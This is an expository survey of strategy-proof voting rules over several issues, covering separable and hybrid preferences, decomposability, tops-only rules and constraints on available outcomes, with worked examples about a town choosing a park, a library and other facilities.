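In an online vote, a voter may be able to create several accounts. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) studies rules defined for any number of voters. A rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody gains by casting extra copies of her vote, and it satisfies *participation* if nobody is better off not voting.

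Suppose Ana adds one copy of her vote. False-name-proofness implies that she doesn't prefer the new outcome to the old one. Participation, applied to the copy as if it were another voter with the same ranking, implies that she doesn't prefer the old outcome to the new one. Rankings are strict, so the two outcomes are the same. The rule therefore depends only on which rankings occur, not on how many voters have them, so it is anonymous.

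False-name-proofness rules out majority voting on the library, because if Ana is the only one of three voters who wants it, she can win with two additional accounts. For separable preferences over yes/no issues, Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite a 2024 result by Fioravanti and Massó that only two kinds of committee are strategy-proof, false-name-proof and able to produce every combination of decisions. Under these committees, each proposal passes either whenever at least one voter supports it or only when all voters do.

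If the same requirement applies to every proposal, these rules are also tops-only, satisfy participation and treat all proposals alike. Bonifacio and Fioravanti drop strategy-proofness and show that, when all rankings are admissible, no false-name-proof rule that can produce every combination has these three properties. Adding any single non-separable ranking to the separable domain also makes the properties incompatible.

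## When every strategy-proof rule splits into one rule per issue

With separable preferences, each of the 54 rules left to the town consists of a rule for the park and a rule for the library. Such a rule is *decomposable*, meaning that the outcome on each issue depends only on how the voters rank the positions on that issue.

### Using only peaks and splitting by issue

Neither decomposability nor the tops-only property implies the other. A generalized dictatorship, which gives each issue its own dictator, has both. Suppose a town holds one majority vote between park sizes 1 and 3 and another on the library. This rule is decomposable, but a voter whose ideal park size is 2 may prefer either 1 or 3, so the voters' peaks don't determine the outcome.

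Conversely, a rule that selects the most common peak uses only peaks but links the issues. Suppose four of seven voters have peak (1,1) and three have peak (3,0), so the outcome is (1,1). If two of the four stop wanting the library, (1,1) and (1,0) get two votes each and (3,0) wins with three votes. The park grows from size 1 to size 3, although nobody's ideal park size has changed.

Voters can manipulate that rule, but Border and Jordan give a strategy-proof and unanimous example. Ana and Ben choose budgets for the park and the library, and each ranks pairs of budgets by their straight-line distance from an ideal pair. The rule picks the pair closest to Ben's ideal among those in which neither budget exceeds Ana's ideal and the library's budget falls short of her ideal by at least as much as the park's does.

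If Ana's ideal is (6,6) and Ben's is (3,5), in millions, the outcome is (4,4). If Ben's ideal is (3,3) instead, the outcome is (3,3). Only Ben's ideal for the library has changed, but the park's budget has fallen from 4 million to 3 million. Still, neither voter can gain by lying. Ben always gets the best pair open to him. When his ideal is (3,5), Ana can obtain exactly the pairs with at most 5 million for the library and at most 8 million in total, and (4,4) is the closest of these to (6,6).

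The rule is strategy-proof only because both voters give the two budgets equal weight. If Ana gave squared deviations in the park's budget three times as much weight, she would prefer (5,3) to (4,4), and she could get it by reporting (5,3) as her ideal.

### Border and Jordan's theorem

When voters may weigh the issues differently, no such links are possible. Border and Jordan consider separable quadratic preferences with every possible ideal point and all positive weights. They show that a rule is unanimous and strategy-proof on this domain if and only if it consists of one unanimous, strategy-proof rule for each issue, applied to the voters' ideal points on that issue. They extend this result to all separable star-shaped preferences. They also prove that the rule uses only ideal points, which Moulin had assumed.

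The rules for single issues are *uncompromising*, meaning that a voter who wants more than the outcome can't change it by asking for even more. Border and Jordan mention one such rule, which the oil companies of the Iranian Consortium adopted in 1954 to set Iran's yearly output. Each company named a level, and the consortium chose the highest level for which companies holding at least 70 per cent of the shares had asked for that much or more.

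The different weights are essential to the proof. To isolate the park's budget, Border and Jordan replace the voters' preferences one at a time with preferences that give the park very little weight and whose ideal points match the outcome on every other issue. Strategy-proofness keeps the outcome on the other issues almost fixed during these changes. The voters then disagree only about the park, so the one-issue theory applies.

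The theorem fails as soon as preferences are slightly non-separable. Suppose Ana decides the park's budget and Ben the library's. Ana's ideal is 4 million for the park and 2 million for the library, but each extra million for the library lowers the park budget she likes best by 0.1 million. Ben's ideal is 3 million for the park and 5 million for the library, and he cares about both budgets equally. If he reports honestly, the library gets 5 million. Ana can obtain any park budget alongside that, so a strategy-proof rule must give her the one she likes best, 3.7 million. Ben thinks this is too much, and he can reduce it by asking for more library money. If he reports a library ideal of 5.07 million, the park gets about 3.69 million, and he likes the result slightly better.

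Border and Jordan prove that every rule except a dictatorship has this problem, however small the bound on the terms that link the issues. They leave open whether this happens because voters link the issues differently from one another or because the way each voter links them may vary. If all voters shared one fixed pattern of links, a single change of coordinates would make everyone's preferences separable.

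### Le Breton and Sen's theorem

In *Separable Preferences, Strategyproofness, and Decomposability*, Le Breton and Sen (1999) prove the corresponding result for issues with finitely many positions and rankings without ties. If preferences are separable and the domain has enough lexicographically separable rankings, every strategy-proof rule that can select every alternative is decomposable.

Such rankings let us separate the issues quickly once we know that a rule is tops-only. Suppose that changing Ana's peak from (2,1) to (2,0) changes the park's size from 1 to 3. Take two rankings with these peaks in which the park matters most and the sizes are ranked in the same order, say 2, 1, 3. When her peak is (2,0), Ana gets size 3, but she could get size 1 by reporting the ranking with peak (2,1), and she would prefer that whatever happens to the library. If the order were 2, 3, 1, she would gain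 by lying when her peak was (2,1). So the size can't depend on whether she wants the library.

This argument covers only the two lexicographic rankings. The tops-only property extends it to every ranking with the same peaks, so proofs of decomposability usually establish that property first.

Le Breton and Sen also show that no domain larger than the top-separable one admits a strategy-proof rule other than a dictatorship. The reason resembles Ben's manipulation of the budgets. Suppose Ben decides the park's size and Ana decides the library, and we add the voter type who wants a library only with a large park. If Ana is of this type, she must get (3,1) when Ben chooses size 3 and (2,0) when he chooses size 2. If Ben ranks (2,1) first and (3,1) second, he gains by reporting 3 instead of 2.

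Merging linked issues can restore separability. If voters' views on the pool and the court depend on each other but not on the library, the town can treat pool and court as one issue with four positions. But if voters may rank those four positions in any order, one voter must decide both facilities. Le Breton and Sen study a harder version, in which voters may group the issues differently.

### Reading each issue at the peak

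A rule for the park alone needs a single ranking of park sizes from each voter, but a voter whose preferences aren't separable may not have one. A voter with the earlier ranking (2,1), (2,0), (1,1), (3,1), (3,0), (1,0) orders the sizes 2, 1, 3 with a library and 2, 3, 1 without one.

Chatterji and Zeng (2023) propose reading each voter's order of park sizes at the library decision in her own peak, rather than at one decision fixed for all voters. If a voter's peak is (p, z), her *induced marginal preference* over park sizes is the order in which she ranks the sizes when the library decision is z. The voter above has peak (2,1), so her order is 2, 1, 3.

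If we read a voter's preference on an issue with the other issues fixed at her peak, her favourite position is always the one in her peak. Fixing the other issues elsewhere may give a different favourite. The voter who wants a library only with a large park has peak (3,1), but with the park size fixed at 2 she appears to oppose the library. Chatterji and Zeng also warn against methods that yield too many orders on an issue. If a rule for one issue had to be strategy-proof for all those orders, only dictatorships might qualify, and other strategy-proof rules would no longer count as decomposable.

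They call a domain *decomposable* if two things hold for any number of voters:

- Every unanimous, strategy-proof rule splits into unanimous, strategy-proof rules for the separate issues.
- Every combination of such one-issue rules is strategy-proof.

A domain with too many rankings violates the second requirement. On the unrestricted domain, each dictatorship splits into dictatorships by the same voter on every issue, but a rule that combines different dictators for different issues can be manipulated. A domain with too few rankings can violate the first requirement, as the budget example with equal weights shows.

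### Two facilities on one railway

Among the rich domains, those that meet both requirements consist of hybrid preferences extended to several issues. Chatterji and Zeng again use the example of the railway with a metro in the city. Stations 4 to 9 are in the city, and trains reach the suburbs through the hubs at 4 and 9. The region has to place a sports complex at station 2, 4, 6 or 9 and a shopping mall at station 3 or 8.

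A resident near station 2 wants the complex there. Her next choice is station 4, because she has to pass through that hub to reach the other two sites, 6 and 9. With the metro, she may rank those two in either order. Someone in the city may rank the city sites in any order but always prefers hub 4 to station 2.

For several issues, each issue has two thresholds, which may coincide. For the complex, they are stations 4 and 9. A ranking with peak x is *multidimensional hybrid* if, for any a and b that differ on only one issue, a ranks above b in both of these cases:

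- a has x's position on that issue.
- a's position lies strictly between x's and b's, and not strictly between the two thresholds.

The definition allows a voter's order of sites for the complex to depend on where the mall is. One of Chatterji and Zeng's rankings, with the complex listed before the mall, is (2,3), (2,8), (4,3), (4,8), (6,3), (9,3), (9,8), (6,8). This voter prefers the complex at 6 to the complex at 9 if the mall is at station 3, but has the opposite preference if the mall is at 8. Her peak places the mall at 3, so her induced order of sites is 2, 4, 6, 9.

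Such preferences arise if a planner knows which orders are possible on each issue and assumes only *semi-separability*. This requires a voter to prefer a to b if, on every issue where a and b differ, every possible order with her favourite position at the top ranks a's position above b's. Separability would instead require her to use one fixed order on each issue.

The thresholds determine where the domain lies between two extremes, the multidimensional single-peaked domain and the top-separable domain. If the thresholds coincide on every issue, the second case in the definition applies to every intermediate position, and the preferences are multidimensional single-peaked. If the thresholds are at the two ends of every issue, that case never applies, and the preferences are top-separable.

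### The theorem of 2023

A *multidimensional hybrid domain* contains only rankings that are hybrid for the same thresholds, and the orders these rankings induce on each issue must meet two conditions. Two positions are linked if two induced orders differ only in that these positions exchange first and second place. The links must connect all positions, and each position between distinct thresholds must be linked to at least two others. The domain of all multidimensional hybrid preferences and the separable domain both meet these conditions.

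*Theorem. A rich domain is decomposable if and only if it is a multidimensional hybrid domain.*

Here a domain is rich if it is minimally rich, contains two exactly opposite separable rankings, and has the chains of small changes described earlier. A corollary describes all the strategy-proof rules issue by issue. If an issue's thresholds coincide, its rule can be any unanimous rule with fixed ballots. If the thresholds are distinct, the rule must also let one voter decide the issue whenever her ideal position is between the thresholds or at one of them.

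For the sports complex, the table below gives the number of possible orders of the four sites and the number of unanimous, strategy-proof rules for two voters.

| Preferences over sites 2, 4, 6 and 9 | Possible orders | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | 8 | 16 |
| Hybrid, with hubs at 4 and 9 | 14 | 4 |
| Any order | 24 | 2 |

Two of the four hybrid rules are dictatorships. Under the third, the complex goes to Ana's ideal site, unless that site is 2 and Ben's is not, in which case it goes to station 4. The fourth is the same with Ana and Ben exchanged. Ben has no reason to lie under the third rule, because everyone whose ideal site is not 2 prefers 4 to 2. If voters could rank the sites in any order, Ben's ideal site could be 9 and he could still prefer 2 to 4. He would then gain by claiming 2 as his ideal site whenever it was Ana's.

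With three voters, the others can have a little more influence. Suppose every station from 1 to 12 is available and the hubs are still 4 and 9. In one rule that Chatterji and Zeng use in their proof, Ana decides if her ideal site is in the city. If it is outside, Ben and Cora can move the complex towards the city, but only as far as both want and never past the nearer hub. If Ana's ideal site is 1, Ben's is 3 and Cora's is 11, the outcome is 3. If Ben's is 7 instead, the outcome is 4.

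The earlier results for the town follow from the corollary. Multidimensional single-peaked preferences allow all 129 park rules and all 18 library committees. Separable and top-separable preferences require thresholds at sizes 1 and 3, so one voter decides the park. The library has only two positions, so none lies between distinct thresholds, and all 18 committees remain. Any of the three voters can be the one who decides the park, which gives 3 × 18 = 54 rules. The 30-ranking domain also allows exactly these 54 rules, because its rankings are top-separable and induce all six orders of the park sizes.

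### Why rich hybrid domains split

Hybrid rankings are top-separable, so Chatterji and Zeng's earlier result implies that every unanimous, strategy-proof rule on a rich hybrid domain is tops-only. The proof then shows that the outcome on each issue depends only on voters' top choices for that issue.

1. *Suppose Ana's peak changes from (2,0) to (3,0).* By the no-detour condition, a chain of small changes leads from one peak to the other without passing through a peak that includes the library. Steps that leave the peak the same have no effect, by the tops-only property. Steps that change the peak reverse two park sizes throughout her ranking, so every pair that flips differs only in the size of the park. By the flipped-pair argument, the outcome can change only in the size of the park.
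2. *Suppose her peak changes on several issues.* We can change one issue at a time. No step affects the outcome on any other issue, so if her ideal position on some issue stays the same throughout, so does the outcome on that issue.
3. *Suppose several voters' peaks change.* We can change one voter at a time in the same way. The outcome on each issue therefore depends only on the voters' ideal positions on that issue.

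Each one-issue rule is also strategy-proof. Suppose Ana could gain in the park vote by lying, judged by her induced order of sizes. Let Ben and Cora have the same ideal library decision as Ana. By unanimity, the library outcome is then that decision whatever she reports about the park. Her induced order ranks park sizes combined with that decision, so she would prefer the overall outcome she gets by lying, and the rule for both issues would not be strategy-proof.

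Combining strategy-proof one-issue rules preserves strategy-proofness for a different reason. Suppose Ana's lie moves the complex from site a to site b. The rule for the complex uses only ideal sites, so the same lie would move it for any voter who shares Ana's ideal site. Since the rule is strategy-proof, all these voters must prefer a to b. In a hybrid domain, this is possible only if a is their ideal site, or if a lies between that site and b and not strictly between the hubs. By the definition of the domain, Ana then prefers a to b wherever the mall is. The same holds for every other issue that her lie affects. If we undo the changes one issue at a time, each step improves the outcome for her, so she prefers the honest outcome.

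### Why other rich domains do not

The other half of the theorem assumes that a rich domain is decomposable. Any combination of strategy-proof one-issue rules must then be strategy-proof, and each combination that Chatterji and Zeng choose excludes certain rankings from the domain.

Let Ana decide the park and Ben everything else. If her ideal size were 1 but she ranked (3,0) above (1,0), she would gain by reporting size 3 whenever Ben opposed the library. The domain therefore cannot contain such a ranking, so all rankings are top-separable and all strategy-proof rules are tops-only. Chatterji and Zeng then show that the rules for each issue are tops-only too. Their taxonomy of one-issue domains implies that the induced orders on each issue are single-peaked or hybrid, where the hybrid thresholds may be at the two ends.

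These orders describe each voter's preferences only when the other issues are fixed at her peak, but the definition of a hybrid ranking also covers all other combinations. Suppose the induced orders of park sizes are single-peaked, the median of three ideal sizes decides the park, and Ben decides the library. If the ideal sizes are 1 for Ana, 2 for Ben and 3 for Cora, the park has size 2. Ana could raise it to 3 by reporting 3, so strategy-proofness requires that she prefer size 2 to size 3 whatever Ben decides about the library. If the induced orders are hybrid, the proof uses the rule in which Ana decides within the city.

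### Domains outside the theorem

The theorem applies only to rich domains, and some decomposable domains are not rich. Chatterji (2018) lists the lexicographically separable domain as one that the related connected-plus condition excludes. Le Breton and Sen's theorem covers such domains, but it requires separability, which the domain of 30 rankings does not satisfy. So neither theorem includes the other.

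Ties cause a separate difficulty. If Ana decides whether to build the library but has no opinion on it, a rule can break the tie by building it exactly when her ideal park has size 3. She has no reason to lie, and nobody else can affect the library, but the decision now depends on her preference about the park. Le Breton and Sen treated rankings with ties in a separate paper, *Strategyproofness and decomposability* (1995).

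Decomposition takes a weaker form when rules choose lotteries. In *The structure of strategy-proof random social choice functions over product domains* (2012), Chatterji, Roy and Sen show that, with lexicographically separable preferences, strategy-proof rules draw a list of dictators, one for each issue, with fixed probabilities. The draws for different issues may be correlated. Suppose Ana's peak is (1,1) and Ben's is (3,0). If one coin toss picks who decides both issues, the outcome is (1,1) or (3,0). If each issue has its own toss, (1,0) and (3,1) are also possible. The probabilities for each issue are the same in both cases, but the lotteries over complete outcomes differ. In *The structure of (local) ordinal Bayesian incentive compatible random rules* (2020), Karmokar and Roy extend Le Breton and Sen's result to random rules in a form they call marginal decomposability.

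The 2023 theorem also requires finitely many positions on each issue, so it doesn't cover budgets that can take any value. For that case, Chatterji and Zeng point to a 2020 result by Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi about voters who have ideal points and a general measure of distance. Taking the median on each issue is strategy-proof exactly when the measure satisfies *orthant monotonicity*, which means, roughly, that moving an outcome to a voter's ideal position on one issue never takes it further from her ideal point overall. A voter who judges budgets only by the larger of the two deviations satisfies this condition, although her preferences are not separable in Border and Jordan's sense. Ana's preferences violate it, since her ideal park budget falls as the library's rises.

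## When some combinations are unavailable

Until now the town could combine any park size with any library decision. Suppose its budget cannot cover both the largest park and the library. This rules out (3,1), and the five remaining alternatives no longer form a product set.

Let Ana's peak be (3,1), Ben's (3,0) and Cora's (2,1). Two of them want size 3 and two want the library, so separate majorities select (3,1), which the town cannot afford. The town could instead ask each voter to name an available alternative. Ana would then name her next choice, and the majorities would select it whether it is (3,0) or (2,1). A multidimensional single-peaked ranking with peak (3,1) can have either as the next choice, so the three peaks no longer determine the outcome.

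### Peaks that are always available

In *Voting under constraints*, Barberà, Massó and Neme (1997) avoid the second difficulty by assuming that every voter's peak is available, so nobody in the town may have the peak (3,1). They prove that strategy-proof rules must then still be generalized median schemes, which use only the voters' peaks. But some of these schemes can select an unavailable alternative even though it is no voter's peak. Suppose the town takes the median park size and builds the library if at least one voter wants it. If Ana and Ben have peak (3,0) and Cora has peak (2,1), the outcome is (3,1), which is unavailable.

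The *intersection property* excludes such schemes by coordinating the decisions on different issues. In the town, any group able to secure a park of size 3 must share a member with any group able to secure the library. If two such groups had no common member, one could ask for (3,0) and the other for (2,1), and the rule would select the unavailable (3,1). If they always overlap, (3,1) cannot win, because the common member would have to want both the size 3 park and the library.

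Suppose an anonymous rule with three voters requires *a* votes for size 3 and *b* votes for the library. The two groups always overlap when a + b is at least 4. Requiring a simple majority for each passes this test, since 2 + 2 = 4. Combining the median park with a one-vote library fails, since 2 + 1 = 3. Of the 18 anonymous rules the town had when every combination was available, 14 pass. If the rules need not be anonymous, 1,331 of the 2,322 pass.

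With more issues, simple majorities may also fail. Suppose a town can spend up to 10 million in total on a park, a library and a pool, and the voters' ideal budgets are (5, 5, 0), (5, 0, 5) and (0, 5, 5). The median for each project is 5 million, which adds up to 15 million. Taking the smallest requested budget for each project never overspends, because the sum cannot exceed any voter's own total, but here it would spend nothing.

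Border and Jordan doubted that anyone could find a transparent description of strategy-proof rules for every kind of constraint. *Strategy-Proof voting on Compact Ranges* (Barberà, Massó and Serizawa, 1998) extends the 1997 result to continuous problems like this one, again for voters whose peaks are available. The schemes that always respect the constraint are those that satisfy the intersection property, and for essentially every shape of the available set, some of these schemes are not dictatorships.

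### Voters who want what they cannot have

The assumption that voters' peaks lie in the rule's range is often implausible, since a budget constraint matters most to people who want more than it allows. In *Voting by Committees under Constraints*, Barberà, Massó and Neme (2005) call their own earlier assumption unrealistic in some cases and drop it for yes/no issues. They define a voter's *top* as her best alternative in the rule's range, while her peak may lie outside it. They show that a strategy-proof rule must still be voting by committees, with each voter supporting the projects in her top.

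A town that can afford a pool or a court, but not both, shows how much the assumption achieved. The available alternatives are "pool", "court" and "neither". If nobody's peak is to have both, separable preferences allow only four rankings of these three:

- pool, neither, court
- court, neither, pool
- neither, pool, court
- neither, court, pool

Suppose a town can build a pool or a court, but not both. If no voter would like both, voters' rankings of the three possible outcomes are single-peaked on a line with "neither" in the middle, and separate majority votes on each facility select the median of their top choices. A voter who would like both ranks "neither" last, which adds the two missing rankings. All six rankings are then possible, and by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the only strategy-proof rules that can select each of the three outcomes are dictatorships. For example, suppose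 the town uses separate majority votes, and Ana wants both but prefers the pool, Ben wants only the court, and Cora wants neither. If Ana votes for the pool, each facility gets one vote and the town builds nothing. If she votes for the court, it wins, and she prefers that to nothing.

For larger problems, Barberà and colleagues divide the projects into the smallest blocks that the town can decide independently of one another. If the town can afford the library whatever it decides about the pool and the court, the library forms one block, and the pool and the court form another. Each problem has only one division into smallest blocks.

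The rules possible within each block depend on whether preferences are additive or merely separable. A voter has *additive* preferences if she assigns a positive or negative number to each project and ranks combinations by their sums. With additive preferences, a block with three or more available outcomes must have a dictator, although different blocks may have different dictators. A block with two available outcomes may use any committee to choose between them. If preferences must be separable but need not be additive, a rule that can select at least three alternatives must be a dictatorship unless every block consists of a single project. The table gives the number of strategy-proof rules for three voters that can select every available alternative.

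| What the town can build | Additive preferences | Separable preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Any combination of pool, court and library | 5,832 | 5,832 |
| Exactly one of pool and court, library optional | 324 | 3 |
| At most one of pool and court, library optional | 54 | 3 |

The gap arises because a separable ranking, unlike an additive one, can order the pool and the court differently depending on whether the library is built. Suppose Ana has such a ranking and would like all three projects, but the town must build exactly one of the pool and the court. Her top is the pool with the library, but without the library she prefers the court. Ben wants only the pool and Cora only the court. If the town holds one majority vote between the pool and the court and another on the library, the pool wins and the library fails. Ana could have got the court, which she prefers to the pool alone, by voting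 for it.

The town where (3,1) is excluded has the same difficulty. If some voters may have the peak (3,1) and vote for their best available alternative, voters can manipulate all 14 anonymous rules that satisfy the intersection property. For example, under the two majorities, suppose Ana ranks the alternatives (3,1), (3,0), (2,1), (1,1), (2,0), (1,0) from best to worst, Ben's peak is (1,0) and Cora's is (2,1). If Ana votes for (3,0), the outcome is (2,0), since only Cora supports the library. If Ana votes for (2,1) instead, the outcome is (2,1), which she prefers.

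Chatterji and Zeng (2019) remark that such schemes reduce to dictatorships when the available set is not a product set. The town has a small exception, in which Ana chooses any available alternative but Ben may raise the park from size 1 to size 2. Whether he wants to depends only on whether his ideal size is 1, even if his peak is (3,1), so neither can gain by lying.

### Alternatives described by their properties

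The flipped-pair argument shows that a strategy-proof rule can depend only on how voters rank the alternatives it sometimes selects. In *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice*, Nehring and Puppe (2007) therefore consider only the available alternatives and study the structure of voters' rankings of them.

They describe each alternative by yes/no properties. The town's five alternatives need three: "the park has at least size 2", "the park has size 3" and "there is a library". The negation of a property is also a property. An alternative y lies *between* x and z if it has every property that x and z share. For instance, (2,0) lies between (3,0) and (2,1), which share only the property "the park has at least size 2". A ranking is *generalized single-peaked* if the voter prefers y to z whenever y lies between her peak and z.

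We can get the familiar preference domains by choosing suitable properties. Properties of the form "at least size k" give single-peaked preferences on a line, and one property per project gives separable preferences over yes/no issues. If the properties are "is x" and "is not x" for every alternative x, no alternative lies between two others, so every ranking is admissible.

Two alternatives are *neighbours* if no other alternative lies between them. Nehring and Puppe call a domain of generalized single-peaked rankings rich if it meets two conditions:

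- For any neighbours x and y, some ranking has x first and y second.
- If y does not lie between x and z, some ranking with peak x places z above y.

On such a domain, every strategy-proof rule that can select every alternative depends only on the voters' peaks. The first condition makes neighbours linked, and from any alternative a chain of neighbours leads to Ana's peak, with Ana preferring each alternative to the one before it. So the earlier proof with links applies when there are two voters.

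Nehring and Puppe extend the result to more voters by induction, and their proof identifies the shape that option sets must have. They call a set *gated* if, for every alternative x, it contains one member that lies between x and each of the set's members. On a line the gated sets are the intervals, and on a grid they are the boxes. This partly answers the objection that the option-set method depends on guessing the right shape, because the properties determine the shape.

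If the only gated sets are single alternatives and the whole set, the rule must be a dictatorship. This is the case on the unrestricted domain, and Nehring and Puppe find that it is also the case when a town divides a fixed sum among three public goods and voters have additive preferences with diminishing returns for each good. The shared budget, which made separability meaningless, also leads to dictatorship here.

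### Voting on properties

Once a rule uses only peaks, it has to decide each property by a separate vote, in which a voter supports a property if her peak has it. Nehring and Puppe call this *voting by issues*. An issue is a property together with its negation, so a park with three possible sizes has two issues. The winning properties must also be compatible, and Nehring and Puppe give a simpler version of the intersection property that ensures this.

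A *critical family* is a set of properties that no alternative has all of, though if any one is removed, some alternative has all the rest. In the town, "size 3" and "library" form such a family. The condition requires that whenever we pick one winning coalition for each property in a critical family, some voter belongs to every coalition we picked.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose no voter belongs to all the coalitions. Give each voter a peak that has every property in the family except one whose coalition she is outside. Then all members of each coalition support its property, so every property in the family wins, but no alternative has them all.

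The condition is sufficient because it ensures that the winning properties are compatible. If they were not, some of them would form a critical family, and the coalitions that voted for them would share a voter. Her peak would then have every property in that family, which is impossible.

The 1997 version by Barberà and colleagues also relates incompatible properties to winning coalitions, but it is not restricted to minimal families. With that restriction, anonymous rules can be tested by adding up the required votes. Suppose three voters can have at most two of the pool, the court and the library. The three projects form a critical family, and three winning coalitions, one for each project, are certain to share a voter only if the votes required for the projects add up to at least 7. Simple majorities fail, as they did with the three budgets, because 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. Requiring unanimity for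 one project and a majority for each of the others is enough, because 3 + 2 + 2 = 7.

The same arithmetic rules out anonymous rules for three voters when they may rank three alternatives in any order. The properties "is not a", "is not b" and "is not c" form a critical family, so the votes they require must add up to at least 7. With three voters, the votes required for a property and for its negation add up to 4, so the requirements for "is a", "is b" and "is c" add up to at most 5. But no alternative has two of these last three properties, so the requirements for any two of them must add up to at least 4. Adding the three pairs counts each requirement twice and gives at least 12, so the three requirements must add up to at least 6, which is a contradiction.

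With an odd number of voters, majority voting on every property works exactly when all critical families are pairs. Nehring and Puppe show that this holds when any three alternatives have a *median*, an alternative that lies between every two of them. The town without (3,1) meets this condition, and so do lines, trees and grids. If some three alternatives have no median, an anonymous rule must require a majority of at least two thirds for some property.

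### Which available sets allow compromise

Chatterji and Zeng approach constraints from the opposite direction, by asking what the available set must look like if a flexible lottery rule exists. They keep the connected-plus domains from earlier, but count a rule as unanimous if it selects the voters' common best available alternative. They also make an assumption of their own, that voters with the same peak always have the same best available alternative. Their Theorem 3 is this:

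*Under this assumption, if a minimally rich, connected-plus domain has a unanimous, strategy-proof lottery rule with the compromise property, the available set is itself a product set. The voters' rankings of it are multidimensional single-peaked on lines or trees.*

Conversely, a rule of this kind exists whenever the available set and the rankings have that form.

Chatterji and Zeng show with an example why they need the assumption. In the town's terms, let (1,0) and (3,1) be unavailable, and let a fair coin decide whether the town adopts Ana's or Ben's best available alternative. This rule is only a random dictatorship. Yet if Ana's peak is (1,0), Ben's is (3,0), and both rank (2,0) second, then (2,0) is Ana's best available alternative and has probability ½. So the rule has the compromise property, although the available set is not a product set. The rule also depends on more than peaks,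 because Ana could have the same peak but rank (1,1) second.

The assumption is strong, as Chatterji and Zeng concede, and in the town example it already gives most of the result. If all multidimensional single-peaked rankings are admissible, the assumption holds exactly when the available set is gated. With at least two positions left on each issue, only three sets qualify: all six alternatives, those with sizes 1 and 2, and those with sizes 2 and 3. All three are product sets, whatever the rule. The theorem is more informative for smaller domains and for domains not assumed to be single-peaked.

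### Peaks and best available alternatives

These results differ in which alternative from a voter's ranking a rule may use. If every peak is available, as in the 1997 paper, a voter's peak is also their best available alternative. If not, the outcome may still depend only on voters' best available alternatives, which is the tops-only property in Weymark's sense, even though two voters with the same peak can affect it differently. In their 1999 paper on maximal domains, Barberà and colleagues therefore define generalized median schemes by tops on the available set, and note that the difference disappears when the set is a box.

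A town with single-peaked preferences can therefore preserve the stronger property by ruling out size 3, both with and without the library. Everyone with peak (3,1) then likes (2,1) best among the remaining alternatives. Ruling out size 2 instead would also leave a product set, but because of the gap in the middle, a voter's peak would no longer always determine their best available alternative.

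With separable preferences, even ruling out size 3 is not enough, because a voter whose ideal size is 3 may like size 1 or size 2 next. The four remaining alternatives amount to two yes/no issues, and every strategy-proof rule that can select each of the four is voting by committees. The voters' best available alternatives determine the outcome, but the town has to ask for them on the ballot because it cannot infer them from the peaks.

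## What is gained and lost by using only peaks

With a tops-only rule, a town can ask each voter to mark one of six options instead of submitting one of 720 rankings. Each voter then has 5 possible false reports instead of 719. If preferences are multidimensional single-peaked, a rule for three voters needs one outcome for each of 6³ = 216 lists of peaks, instead of one for each of 52³ = 140,608 profiles. In the club with ten candidates, each voter makes ten yes-or-no marks instead of ranking 1,024 possible memberships.

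Using only peaks also makes it easier to check whether a rule is strategy-proof. The check compares honesty with every lie, for every voter, every true ranking and every combination of the others' reports. On the single-peaked domain, this takes 3 × 52 × 52² × 51, or about 21.5 million, comparisons if the outcome may depend on whole rankings, but 3 × 52 × 6² × 5 = 28,080 if it depends only on peaks.

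Using only peaks also makes it easier for a voter to search for a profitable lie. Chatterji and Zeng note that this search can be computationally hard under rules that use a lot of information about preferences. The difference can matter only if some voters' preferences fall outside the domain, because a strategy-proof rule offers no profitable lie when all preferences belong to the domain.

### Why proofs become shorter

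If a rule is tops-only, we can replace the voters' rankings with any others that have the same peaks without changing the outcome. Suppose Ana and Ben use an efficient, strategy-proof, tops-only rule to decide whether to build a pool and a court, and their preferences are separable. Ana's peak is to build neither, (0,0), and Ben's is to build both, (1,1). They may both prefer the court alone, (0,1), to the pool alone, (1,0), and efficiency then rules out (1,0). The rule therefore can't select (1,0) for any other rankings with these peaks. If both prefer the pool to the court, the same argument rules out (0,1), so the outcome must be Ana's peak or Ben's.

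Efficiency alone would not have shown this. If Ana prefers the pool to the court and Ben prefers the court to the pool, their rankings are exact opposites, so all four alternatives are efficient.

The tops-only property also lets researchers extend theorems from small domains to larger ones. Every separable ranking has the same peak as some lexicographically separable ranking. So if a rule on the separable domain is tops-only, its outcomes for lexicographically separable rankings determine all its other outcomes. Chatterji and Zeng used this to extend the 2012 result on lotteries over dictators beyond lexicographic preferences.

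### Three projects that nobody wants together

Suppose the town votes on a pool, a court and a library. Each voter scores each project and ranks combinations by the total score of the projects they include.

| | Pool | Court | Library | All three | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cora | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The peaks are (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (0,1,1), so every project gets two votes out of three. Issue-by-issue majority selects (1,1,1), although all three voters prefer (0,0,0). (Some combinations have equal scores, but tiny changes to the scores would break these ties without affecting the example.)

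The ballots omit both the rest of each voter's ranking and the strength of their preferences. A full ranking would show that Ana prefers no projects to all three. It would not show how strongly she feels, since her ranking would be the same if her score for the library were −30.

Benoît and Kornhauser (2009), in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*, give an example with the same structure, in which three voters elect a sheriff, a judge and a fire chief. Each voter supports two of the three winners, and each winner gets two of the three votes. Yet everyone would prefer the three losing candidates, because each voter cares most about the one post where her candidate lost.

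With two yes/no issues and an odd number of voters, majority voting is efficient. The majority on one issue shares at least one voter with the majority on the other, and that voter gets her peak. A similar argument applies to the park and the library if preferences are multidimensional single-peaked and the town takes the median on each issue. Let m be the outcome and y any other alternative. On each issue where they differ, more than half of the voters have a peak at m's position or on the side away from y. Some voter belongs to both majorities. Since m lies between her peak and y, she prefers m. Three majorities need not share a voter, which is why the example needs three projects.

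### Is the tops-only property to blame?

With full rankings, the town could keep issue-by-issue majority voting but build nothing whenever every reported ranking places (0,0,0) above the majority's choice. In the example, the outcome would then be (0,0,0).

Suppose that Ana's scores for the three projects are 1, −2 and −4, so she wants only the pool, and that Ben's and Cora's scores are as before. If she reports honestly, the pool and the library each get two votes. The outcome is (1,0,1), which is Ben's peak, so the safeguard doesn't apply, and Ana's total is −3. If she instead pretends to want the court by reporting the ranking from the table, all three projects get a majority, and all three reported rankings place (0,0,0) above building everything. The town then builds nothing, which raises Ana's total to 0.

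Adding up the voters' scores fails for a similar reason. In the original example, each project has a total score of −1, so the town would reject all three. If Ana claimed a score of 4 for the pool, its total would be 2. The town would build it, and she would get 1 instead of 0.

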